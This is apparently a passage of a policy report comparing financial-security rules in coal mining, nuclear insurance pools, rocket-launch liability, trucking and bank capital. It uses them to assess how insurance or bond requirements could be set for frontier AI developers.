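West Virginia came close to this in March 2020, when ERP Environmental Fund laid off its workers and stopped mining. ERP held more than 100 permits, and its insolvency threatened to bankrupt the state's whole fund (Marshall, *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program*, 2021). Environmental groups sued over the fund, and in August 2021 the Interior Department told the state that its programme violated federal law. State auditors found no backup plan in case the fund became insolvent, and 70 companies had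 fallen $5.3 million behind on the taxes that support it (Associated Press, *West Virginia audit*, 2021).

Virginia's pool is much smaller. A 2024 study for the state, cited by Cromer, DeVaughan and colleagues in *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, found that the pool had $13.2 million and that nine companies each had restoration liabilities larger than that. One of them, A&G Coal, had liabilities of more than $190 million, over fourteen times the pool. Virginia banned self-bonds in 2014 but still accepts A&G's old ones, although a senior company official said in 2025 that A&G was $41 million in debt. Cromer and colleagues work for groups that campaign for stricter bonding, but the figures for the pool come from the state's study.

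Coal companies also tend to fail together. A fall in demand hurts all of them at once and reduces the fund's income, because the fees depend on how much coal they mine. West Virginia University's Bridge Initiative (2024) identifies this as a threat to the state's fund. A pool of frontier developers would have only a few members, so it would start with the concentration that nearly ruined West Virginia's fund.

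### The hardrock rule that EPA abandoned

Self-bonding had failed earlier at hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper. In comments on Idaho's mining rules, the Idaho Conservation League (2019) cited an operator that had guaranteed $4.2 million of restoration costs at three Nevada mines. The guarantees became worthless when the operator went bankrupt. In 2001 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees mining on much of the country's public land, stopped accepting self-bonds from hardrock operators. It judged that a company sound enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another form of security.

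Restoration bonds mainly cover work that a mine's owner has planned from the start. They may not pay for a burst dam or toxic waste that escapes into a river. The Superfund law of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous sites, was meant to cover such losses too. It required EPA to make certain industries show that they could pay amounts in line with the risk from the hazardous substances they handle.

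EPA went decades without writing such a rule. The league and other groups sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court approved a timetable. EPA proposed a rule for hardrock mines that December. A year later, under a new administration, it announced that it would not issue the rule.

EPA argued mainly that most of the expensive sites dated from before modern mining regulation, and that federal and state rules now made it unlikely that taxpayers would have to pay for a working mine. It had estimated that the rule would cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year and save the government about $15 million. Mining companies added that the rule would duplicate bonds they had already posted. Environmental groups replied that regulated mines still released toxic waste and left the public with bills.

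The estimate is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because it only compares the industry's costs with the government's savings. It doesn't count any pollution that mines would have prevented because they had more to lose, and Shavell's case for financial responsibility depends on that benefit.

The appeals court upheld EPA's decision in 2019. The statute did not define "risk", and the court accepted EPA's view that it meant financial risk to taxpayers, not risk to health and the environment. The court deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024 while leaving earlier rulings in place. A legislature that wanted an AI requirement to deter accidents would be wise to say so in the statute and to set a minimum amount itself. The Superfund law left both to EPA, which did not propose a rule for mines until 36 years later.

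### A known cost and an uncertain loss

Restoration is nearly certain to be necessary, and an engineer can estimate its cost from the mining plan, whereas the harm from an AI accident may never happen and nobody knows how large it would be. The coal rules make a similar distinction, requiring a bond for the full cost of restoration but liability insurance for injuries and property damage, with a minimum of $300,000 per accident and $500,000 in total.

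The main reason is the cost of tying up money. Suppose a mining company deposits $100 million, and the deposit earns 3 percentage points a year less than the company could earn by investing the money in its business. The company gives up $3 million a year to secure clean-up work that it will have to pay for anyway.

The frontier developer in the earlier worked example has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. A $60 billion deposit would cost it $1.8 billion a year in lost earnings. That is more than the total expected harm of $1 billion a year, and three times the $600 million a year that fairly priced insurance for the same sum would cost. There is an 82% chance that nobody would need the money in the first twenty years. An insurer also has to hold capital, but it can use the same capital to back policies against many unrelated risks.

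The developer in the example has only $20 billion, so it could not make the deposit. Economists call this a liquidity constraint. Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy argued in 1993 that it is one of the main limits on environmental bonds, because a bond large enough to deter serious harm may be more than a worthwhile firm can raise.

A surety bond ties up less cash, but it is poorly suited to accidents. At a coal mine, the surety loses money only if the company fails before restoring the land. An AI catastrophe would itself probably ruin the developer, so the surety would bear the risk of the accident, as an insurer does. It would either charge for that risk or demand collateral, which would bring back the liquidity problem. Even in mining, the Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state governments, told GAO that surety bonds are designed for shorter, well-defined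 obligations. Some states instead use trust funds to pay for water treatment that could last indefinitely.

Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed bonds in 1990 for activities whose harm is uncertain. A company would deposit enough to cover the worst harm experts thought plausible, and would get money back as evidence showed the danger was smaller. This would put the burden of proof on the company and reward it for researching its own risks, which is attractive for AI. But no developer could deposit enough to cover the worst plausible harm from frontier AI. Refunds would also be harder to justify than they are for mines. An inspector can see that trees have grown back on a mined hillside, but years without an accident are weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the developer keeps replacing it with a more capable one.

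### Who decides that a bond is forfeit

At a coal mine, the regulator decides whether the company has defaulted. If it finds a default, it must tell the company and the surety why, and how they can still avoid forfeiting the bond. Shogren and colleagues warned that whoever holds a bond has a reason to find fault and keep the money. The coal rules reduce that temptation, because the regulator must spend a forfeited bond on the land it secured and return whatever is left.

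Coal regulators have more often been too slow to act. Federal officials told GAO that forcing a struggling operator to pay for more restoration might bankrupt it. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation*, an audit published in October 2026, counts more than 5,000 coal permits, over half of them with no production since 2000. Some of those sites are partly restored, but hundreds are not. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reports that regulators have not forced the owners to act or proposed a systematic remedy. The federal mining regulator does not track how long restoration takes, and it lost 35% of its staff between 2024 and May 2026.

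A mining company can gain by delaying restoration even when its bond would cover the full cost. Suppose restoration would cost $10 million, a surety charges 2% a year for the bond, and the company can earn 5% a year on its money. Each year of waiting costs the company $200,000 in premiums and earns it $500,000, so it will wait until the regulator threatens to call in the bond.

Forfeiture would be much harder to judge for harm from AI. If criminals used a model to help shut down a power grid, someone would have to decide whether the criminals could have done it without the model and whether the developer was responsible. With billions of dollars at stake, the developer would contest both points, and victims might wait years for the money.

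A bond would work better for a developer's more predictable duties. If a developer went bankrupt, for example, someone would still have to guard its models' weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A regulator could estimate the cost of secure storage in advance and check whether the developer had arranged it, much as mining regulators do with plans to fill in a mine.

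## Nuclear power and pooled insurance

Neither a reactor owner nor a frontier developer could deposit enough money to pay for the worst accident it might cause. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US reactor owner insures against part of the loss, and all owners promise to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

### Who pays, and in what order

An owner must hold $500 million of liability insurance for each site with a large reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The NRC licenses reactors and enforces the Price-Anderson Act, which requires owners to hold as much insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The amount is not based on an estimate of the harm an accident could do.

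That amount did not grow in real terms between 1957 and 2019, despite sixty years of experience with reactors. Insurers offered $60 million in 1957, or about $546 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million in 2019, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of an NRC report to Congress.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every owner owes a retrospective premium for each of its large reactors, including the owner whose plant had the accident. The charge is the same for every reactor, with a maximum of $158.026 million per accident. There are 95 reactors in the pool (94 in operation and one closed reactor that still takes part), so the most it can raise is

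95 × $158.026 million ≈ $15.0 billion.

If that is not enough, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which adds $750 million. With the $500 million from the site's own policy, the total is about $16.3 billion. The owners' liability stops there, and Congress decides whether victims get any more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

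The table applies these rules to four accidents. The smallest is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The largest is roughly the size of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which the Congressional Research Service estimates caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

| Claims and legal costs | The site's policy pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left to Congress |
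|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (Three Mile Island) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47.4 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if each counted as a separate accident, American reactor owners would owe up to $47.8 billion, which is only about half of the damage from Fukushima.

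Victims of a large accident might also have to wait for compensation. An owner owes at most $24.714 million per reactor a year for any one accident, so the pool can collect only about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full $15.0 billion would take seven annual instalments.

No owner has had to pay a retrospective premium under the Act, because no accident has exhausted a site's policy. At Three Mile Island the insurers paid quickly. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent.

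The government originally provided the cover that the pool provides now. In 1957 it promised $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million. Congress created the retrospective premium in 1975, and the government's share shrank as the industry's grew. By late 1982 there were 80 large reactors, with operators liable for $5 million per reactor, and insurers offered $160 million. The combined $560 million matched the original total and ended the government's promise for large reactors.

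The pool depends on having many members. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996, and each reactor that leaves the pool reduces it by $158 million. Five frontier developers on the same terms could raise only $790 million.

Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity do not join the pool. Most of them must carry insurance of $185 per kilowatt of thermal power, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby. A reactor with 250 megawatts of thermal power and a population factor of 1.4 would need about $64.8 million. The government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million.

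### Checking that owners could pay

Owners promise to pay retrospective premiums after a disaster, so the NRC has to judge whether each owner could keep that promise. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* requires an owner to provide evidence that it could pay, both when it receives its licence and every year afterwards. The evidence can be a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility, government securities held by a third party, or certified accounts showing that the owner has enough cash or could generate enough within three months.

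Most owners rely on their cash flow, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. That is a form of self-bonding, which failed in the coal industry, but a reactor owner promises much less relative to its income than coal companies did. Arceneaux and colleagues checked eight owners' 2018 accounts and found that all except FirstEnergy had enough cash flow to pay $50 million per reactor in a single year, twice the current annual maximum. Exelon had the equivalent of about 17 reactors in 2018, for which it would owe at most $429 million a year at today's rate. It had $7.3 billion of cash flow left that year after paying dividends.

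Even a company in serious trouble may pass this test. In 2018, the Californian utility PG&E brought in $4.8 billion of cash from its operations but lost $6.8 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

The test is weaker if an accident at one plant stops others from running. By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had shut down. If the NRC closed similar plants after an American accident, their owners would lose income just as their premiums came due.

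Some owners also have little financial backing. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that 11 limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 plants then operating. Energy groups had set up most of these companies but would not ordinarily be liable for their debts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) replied that such companies had to provide the same proof that they could pay as any other owner, and noted that GAO agreed they probably could.

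### If an owner defaults

After an accident, the insurers that run the pool bill each owner and give it at least 60 days to pay. The standard policy, reproduced in *§ 140.109 Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets each owner's share as a fixed fraction of the loss. If one owner defaults, the others do not have to cover its unpaid share.

The insurers cover defaults themselves, but only up to $30 million per accident, which is little more than one year's instalment on a single reactor. The standard policy also does not require them to cover an owner that was already insolvent when the damage occurred, so a company in PG&E's position might have no cover for its default.

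The NRC can then pay the premium and recover the money from the owner. This payment gives the government a claim on all the owner's assets. If the NRC finds that the owner can afford to repay it but hasn't done so after 120 days, the NRC moves to suspend the owner's licence for 30 days and may then end it.

This penalty threatens the income of an owner that can pay but refuses, whereas the one Wyoming was unwilling to use against the coal company Alpha Natural Resources would have fallen on a company short of money. If an owner cannot pay, the government takes on the credit risk and may never recover the money.

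### How much the pool rewards care

Retrospective premiums compensate victims better than they deter accidents. In a $10 billion accident, a company with a single reactor would owe $100 million even if the accident was at its own plant, while the owners of the other 94 reactors would owe $9.4 billion. A precaution that limited the damage to $5 billion would save the company about $53 million and the other owners about $4.9 billion.

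The other owners therefore have a strong reason to monitor the company, but this charge alone gives the company little reason to listen to them. The company also pays nothing extra in advance for being careless. In 2019 the insurers charged every reactor the same $30,000 a year to take part in the pool.

A nuclear plant owner's main financial reason to be careful is the risk of losing the plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for claims and legal costs, and the damaged reactor never ran again. An AI catastrophe might leave the developer's data centres unharmed, so the developer may not have the same reason to be careful.

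### The liability insurers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of insurance companies with 23 members in 2019, sells the policies that cover each site's liability. Each member takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses. Pooling lets them offer far more cover than any one of them would risk alone on fewer than 60 sites.

There have never been enough accidents for American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) to calculate premiums from claims. Its underwriters use judgement instead, basing premiums mainly on a reactor's size and the people and property near it. They then lower or raise the premium according to the plant's operating record, which includes radioactive releases, abnormal events and compliance with the NRC's rules. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect plants to gather information for these ratings and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less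 harmful.

The premiums are small. A site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover, a rate of 0.22%. A 20% discount for a good record would save its owner $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a one-day shutdown for a safety problem costs its owner more than four times the annual discount.

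Owners also get much of the premium back. ANI puts about three-quarters of it into a reserve, and ten years later returns whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve from 2008, which was 70% of the original premiums. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so a careful owner gets no more of its money back than a careless one.

### The owners' own insurer

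Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that insures the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require property insurance at each site so that an owner could afford to make a damaged reactor safe and decontaminate it. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

NEIL can demand a retrospective premium of ten times a member's annual premium. To make sure members can pay, it requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. At the time of that article, NEIL had never demanded a retrospective premium. It also employs nuclear engineers who work with members to prevent losses.

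NEIL has a stronger reason than ANI to care about accidents that, like Three Mile Island, wreck a reactor but barely harm the public. NEIL also bears part of the liability risk. In 2019 ANI passed 27% of its exposure under each policy to NEIL, so the reactor owners, through NEIL, were collectively providing more than a quarter of the cover the law required them to buy.

### Insurers, the regulator and the industry's inspectors

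Two other bodies inspect the same plants. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating site and can order a reactor to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate each plant and reports the results to the operating company's chief executive. INPO cannot close a plant, but owners can use it to put pressure on a careless operator whose accident could cost them all money.

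Nobody has cleanly measured what the insurers add to this. The NRC, INPO and both insurers oversee every large American reactor, so there is no comparison group like the one Illinois provided for Michigan's fuel tanks. Their effects are also hard to separate by timing, because the NRC tightened its rules, the owners set up INPO and NEIL began business within about two years of the same accident.

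The insurers' ratings also depend partly on inspections by others. ANI considers a plant's record with the NRC, and NEIL considers its INPO rating. When a poor rating raises a premium, the increase may only add a small financial penalty for a problem that the NRC or INPO had already found. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO.

The NRC probably has the largest effect of the four, because a shutdown costs an owner far more than a higher premium. ANI's history also gives little reason to think that insurance alone could keep reactors safe. Its predecessors had insured reactors for two decades before the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The insurers' engineers may catch problems that others miss, and their advice could be worth more than the premium discounts. But the safety record of American reactors is not good evidence that compulsory insurance made them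 safe.

### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan combined unlimited liability with a small security requirement. Its 1961 compensation law made a reactor operator strictly liable for all the damage from an accident, except one caused by an extraordinary natural disaster. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had to hold only ¥120 billion (about $1.1 billion) of security for its Fukushima Daiichi plant. This was more than double the insurance that an American site needs today, but there was no pool of other owners to cover damage above that amount.

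By the mid-2020s TEPCO had paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, including claims for decontamination. That is over 80 times the security it had to hold. The year before the accident, its net assets were about ¥2.5 trillion, so the company was judgment-proof even though it was one of the largest electricity companies in the world. (Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage above $200 billion, a figure that appears to include cleaning up the plant.)

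The private insurers did not pay even the ¥120 billion, because their policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The government covered those risks under a separate contract, and paid. The insurers had little reason to examine the danger, since they would lose nothing if a tsunami flooded the plant, and the government charged a flat-rate fee that did not depend on the height of the sea wall. In 2008 TEPCO's staff received an estimate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but the company put off building defences against one.

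Unlimited liability put the whole company at stake, but it still did not act. Its managers may have doubted the estimate, so the case does not prove that a larger insurance requirement would have changed their minds. An insurer that covered tsunamis would at least have stood to lose billions of yen if the estimate was right.

### How the state financed the difference

The government decided that the exception for natural disasters did not apply, which left TEPCO owing far more than it had. Bankruptcy would have hurt the victims, because the company's bondholders had a legal right to collect first. In September 2011 the government therefore set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep TEPCO solvent while it paid the victims.

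The government gives this corporation special bonds, which the corporation exchanges for cash as claims fall due. It passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant, and TEPCO pays the victims. The corporation then repays the government over several decades, mainly from annual contributions by TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies. TEPCO pays an extra contribution when its finances allow. Taxpayers pay the interest in the meantime. The government raised the limit on these bonds from ¥9 trillion in 2013 to ¥15.4 trillion by the end of 2023.

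The corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares in 2012, which gave it just over half the votes. Existing shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares, and lenders did not have to write off their loans. TEPCO's owners and creditors therefore lost less than they might have in a bankruptcy.

The contributions from other nuclear companies work like a retrospective premium, except that Japan created the obligation to pay only after the accident. The companies did not know they would have to pay for TEPCO's mistakes, so they had no financial reason to check its sea wall beforehand. American owners at least know in advance how much they could owe for an accident at another company's reactor.

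Electricity customers have paid much of the cost, since the companies can include their regular contributions in their prices. Since 2020 customers have also been paying through grid fees, with a planned total of ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years. The government argues that the nuclear companies should have collected this money for compensation before 2011.

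## Rocket launches and how the required amount is set

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, sets the required amount by estimating the harm an accident could do. Before launch, the company must show it can pay that amount. The insurance a US reactor owner must buy depends instead on what insurers will sell.

The estimate is called the maximum probable loss. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines it as the greatest loss "reasonably expected" to result from a launch. Harm to the public counts as reasonably expected if its chance is at least one in ten million. For damage to government property and harm to government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000.

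The company never has to insure for more than $500 million against claims by the public, or $100 million against damage to government property. If the world's insurers will sell only a smaller amount at a reasonable cost, that amount becomes the limit.

### From simulated accidents to a dollar figure

FAA (2021) describes the calculation in a report to Congress. In simplified form, it has four steps.

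1. A computer model simulates thousands of accidents, covering each foreseeable way the rocket could fail and each moment at which it could happen. Every simulated accident has its own probability.
2. For each accident, the model predicts where the debris lands and how many people it kills or seriously injures.
3. The FAA combines the results to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
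4. It takes the largest number of casualties whose chance still reaches the threshold and multiplies it by $3 million.

A similar calculation covers damage to buildings. Suppose the simulations for one launch give these results.

| Casualties | Chance per launch | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |
| At least 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| At least 40 | 1 in 10 million | $120 million |
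| At least 200 | 1 in 100 million | $600 million |

Not counting buildings, the company must insure for $120 million. An accident with 200 casualties is possible but too unlikely to affect the requirement.

Until April 2015 the FAA used a cruder method. It estimated how many people the debris would hit, multiplied that number by 1.5 near the launch site to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, and added half the casualty cost to cover property damage. If it estimated that debris would hit 20 people, the requirement was $90 million for casualties plus $45 million for property. According to GAO, FAA contractors found that the agency's casualty estimates had probably been too high.

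The required amounts vary widely, even for the same rocket at the same site. FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) lists $3 million for a small SpaceX test vehicle in Texas and $261 million for one version of the Atlas V rocket. A Falcon 9 flying from Cape Canaveral needed $45 million of cover to resupply the space station, but $30 million to carry a satellite to a high orbit. A company can therefore reduce its requirement by flying where fewer people are at risk, whereas a tanker owner cannot reduce theirs under the tonnage scale by choosing a safer route.

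The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for the third flight of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, required $48 million of insurance for work on the ground and $500 million for the flight. Since $500 million is the legal maximum, the licence does not show whether the FAA's estimate was higher.

### Where the threshold came from

The FAA chose the threshold of one in ten million partly for the insurance requirements it would produce. In 1996 the agency thought that a launch from a federal site had no more than about a one in a million chance of injuring any member of the public. With a threshold of one in a million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have had to insure. The FAA doubted that Congress had intended this, so it picked a stricter threshold.

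The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an industry group set up to advise the agency, recounts this history in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) and asks for a threshold of one in a million. That would cut the requirement in the example from $120 million to $30 million. The committee points out that the FAA no longer expects the looser threshold to produce negligible amounts, and that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public.

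The first point removes the FAA's original objection but is not itself a reason for less insurance. The second is weak because a thousand launches without a casualty rule out, with 95% confidence, only a casualty rate above roughly one in 330 per launch. That record cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in ten million.

The figure of $3 million per casualty is also disputed. The FAA has used it since 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A study for the agency later suggested roughly doubling it. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) records that by 2021 officials favoured $5 million, which would raise the requirement in the example to $200 million. The industry committee recommended keeping $3 million. Its 29 voting members included SpaceX, Blue Origin, insurers and brokers, but no group representing people who live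 near launch sites.

### The government's conditional promise

If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. GAO put the adjusted amount at $3.1 billion in 2017. The launch company is liable for anything above that. Using the 2017 figure, if a Starship flight caused $5 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay $500 million, the government up to $3.1 billion and SpaceX the remaining $1.4 billion.

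Under the U.S. Code, the government pays its share only after the President sends Congress a compensation plan following the accident and Congress passes a law approving it. This step isn't needed if Congress has already provided the money. The government does not pay claims against a company for harm the company caused by wilful misconduct. Congress has repeatedly postponed the scheme's end date, and the scheme now covers launches whose licence applications arrive by 30 September 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §50915*.

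Launch companies pay no premium for this promise, so a company whose rocket could do $2 billion of damage pays the government no more than one whose rocket could do $600 million. If insurers ordinarily exclude a danger and nobody sells cover for it at a reasonable price, the government may pay from the first dollar instead of only above the insured amount. The committee's example is nuclear material on board. An AI law that copied this provision would move a large part of the risk to taxpayers, because insurers are already excluding AI from many policies.

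### Fixed sums and inflation

Congress indexed the government's layer of coverage to inflation but not the ceiling on the insurance beneath it. By GAO's figures, prices slightly more than doubled between 1989 and 2017, so the ceiling would have had to exceed $1 billion to keep its value. Under the U.S. Code, the Transportation Secretary must review the ceiling every year and propose adjustments, but it was still $500 million in August 2026.

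Trucking shows the same erosion over a longer period. A company that carries ordinary freight for hire between US states in large trucks must have at least $750,000 of liability cover. Congress chose that figure in 1980, and it took full effect in 1985. The US consumer price index averaged 107.6 in 1985 and about 322 in 2025, so matching the original protection would take

$750,000 × 322 ÷ 107.6 ≈ $2.2 million.

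Today's minimum is worth about $250,000 in 1985 dollars. The Transportation Department can raise the minimum without a new law. It began considering an increase in 2014 but gave up in 2017, saying it did not have enough data.

California requires a fixed sum for one AI product, the driverless car. Under the state's Vehicle Code, a manufacturer needs insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million before it tests the cars on public roads, and must keep $5 million of security if it moves on to general use. The sum is per manufacturer, so a company with five cars needs as much as one with 500. The legislature set the sum in 2012, and by 2025 matching its original value would have taken about $7 million.

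A single accident can cost more than the minimum security. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise reportedly settled with the victim for at least $8 million. General Motors could afford this, but a startup with only the minimum security might not have.

California could adopt its rule before driverless cars had any claims history, because a regulator can set a fixed sum without predicting how the cars will fail. A fixed sum suits separate crashes that each harm a few people, but it would work much less well for a software fault that made hundreds of cars crash on the same day.

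### Five ways to set the amount

| Method | Information it needs | How it goes stale | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum (trucks, driverless cars) | Very little once legislators have chosen it | Prices rise and accidents get larger | Firms that lobby against an increase |
| Scale tied to size (tankers) | Tonnage and hull type | The rate per ton loses value, or size stops tracking danger | Firms that lobby over the rate or redesign around it |
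| Site-by-site estimate (mines) | A work plan and contractors' prices | The plan changes or unexpected pollution appears | The company that writes the plan |
| The most insurers will sell (reactors) | Insurers' offers and a view of what price is reasonable | Insurers withdraw after losses, or offer no more as the danger grows | Insurers, by offering less |
| Modelled loss (rockets) | Accident scenarios, their probabilities and their costs | Designs, populations and compensation awards change | Whoever builds the model or picks the threshold |

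Launch law combines the last two methods, because the insurance market can lower the ceiling on the required amount. GAO found that insurers would generally sell about $500 million of cover for a launch. The industry committee said it was unreasonable to expect $300 million to $400 million across the whole industry, and probably impossible. Its members would save money if the FAA agreed. Both claims could still be true, since insurers that can cover one Starship may not be able to cover every company's launches at once.

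The required amount depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonable cost", which the rules do not define. The committee proposed treating insurance as too expensive if its price would stop a company competing in the world launch market. Under that definition, a company with thin profits could ask for a lower requirement even if its rocket were unusually dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

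A requirement based on a modelled loss reflects the actual danger best, but outsiders find it hard to check. The FAA refused the committee full access to its safety contractor's reports. Companies therefore cannot easily tell which precaution would reduce their requirement, and this weakens the incentive to take precautions that makes the method attractive.

### Applying the launch method to AI

The FAA's simulations rely on things engineers can measure, such as a rocket's weight, its flight path and where people live. Unlike a falling engine, a criminal using an AI model chooses the target, learns from failed attempts and may exploit a weakness that nobody had listed. To simulate such attacks, experts would first have to agree on the scenarios, and then on probabilities for events that have never happened.

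The threshold would cause problems even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose a frontier developer could cause only four sizes of loss in a year, with the probabilities shown below. The last column gives the share of expected harm that would remain uncovered if the developer had to insure for the loss in that row.

| Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Expected harm left uncovered |
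|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 97% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 83% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 55% |
| $2 trillion | 0.01% | None |

A threshold of 1% would produce a requirement of $5 billion and leave out most of the expected harm. By the same calculation, the $120 million requirement in the rocket example leaves out only about 7%. The share left out is larger for AI because the losses in this example grow faster than their probabilities fall. The rarest AI accidents may be the main reason to have a requirement, whereas a regulator can safely ignore the rarest rocket accidents.

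The result is also very sensitive to the estimates. If every probability in the table were ten times higher, the 1% threshold would give $100 billion instead of $5 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much. With a threshold as strict as the FAA's, the figure would be $2 trillion, and some legal or market ceiling would determine how much the developer had to buy.

A launch also ends, and insurance for an orbital flight can lapse 30 days after the rocket ignites or releases its payload, whichever is later. A developer, however, cannot recall a model once it has published the weights or a thief has copied them, and someone might use the model to cause harm years later.

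The method would work better for narrower losses. If thousands of businesses depend on one developer's model, an analyst can use their number and daily sales to estimate how much they would lose in a day-long outage. Past outages of other computer services would help the analyst estimate how likely such an outage is.

### What could take the place of tonnage

A legislature could tie the amount to something easier to measure instead of modelling the loss. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the closest equivalent to a ship's tonnage. A developer knows it before release, and an auditor can check it. The European Union's AI Act already uses it to determine which general-purpose models face extra duties.

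A scale based on training compute would become outdated faster than one based on tonnage, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a developer could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the compute, and would need only a ninth of the security. A regulator would have to revise the scale constantly. Developers could also use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions, which the scale would miss.

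Revenue is easy to audit and rises with inflation, but it measures sales more than danger. A requirement of 10% of annualised revenue would have been about $6.7 billion for Anthropic and $4 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, a gap unrelated to the relative safety of their models. A developer that gave away a dangerous model, or was still testing one, would need almost no financial security, even though a thief could steal the model during testing.

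Tested capabilities are the closest measure of the hazard. A regulator could set a higher amount for a model that can break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a biological weapon, and reduce it if the developer has effective safeguards, much as the tanker scale is lower for ships with a double hull. Someone would still have to set a dollar figure for each level, because a test can show that a model can break into a network but not how much damage would follow.

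A developer that tests its own model also has a financial reason not to test thoroughly. If a high score adds $10 billion to the required cover and insurance costs 1% of the sum insured, the developer pays an extra $100 million a year. An outside body would therefore need to run the tests, with full access to the model, and repeat them whenever the developer made the model more capable.

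## Banks and capital against operational losses

Bank regulators have long had to decide how much capital banks must hold against operational losses, which are hard to predict and include the cost of lawsuits, fraud, failed computer systems and misconduct. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, writes the international standard, and each country puts it into its own rules.

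The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* counts fines, punitive damages and private settlements as operational losses, along with losses from hacking, defective products and faulty models. It counts only the bank's own losses, so harm to other people is included only if the bank ends up paying for it.

### A share of funding

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and other assets, funded by €92 billion from depositors and lenders and €8 billion from shareholders. The shareholders' €8 billion is the bank's capital, and the bank has lent it out along with the rest of the money rather than keeping it in a vault.

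If the bank loses a €3 billion lawsuit, its capital falls to €5 billion and it can still repay everyone it owes. If it loses €10 billion, the shareholders lose their entire investment and the bank is €2 billion short of what it owes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes capital as a layer of protection against losses and says governments require it partly because they have to protect depositors when a bank fails.

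A capital rule therefore limits how much of its business a bank can run on borrowed money. Separate rules govern how much cash it keeps.

### A loss expected once in a thousand years

Under Basel II, the previous standard, a large bank could use its own model to set its capital for operational losses if its regulator approved. The model had to estimate the total losses in a year that the bank would expect to exceed only once in a thousand years.

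A bank with ten years of records has only about a 1% chance of having lived through such a year. The answer therefore depended mostly on how the bank's statisticians extended the curve beyond the losses they had seen, and two banks with similar records could arrive at very different amounts. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed ending the use of these models, citing their complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks' results. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* replaced both these models and the simpler methods that smaller banks used with a single formula.

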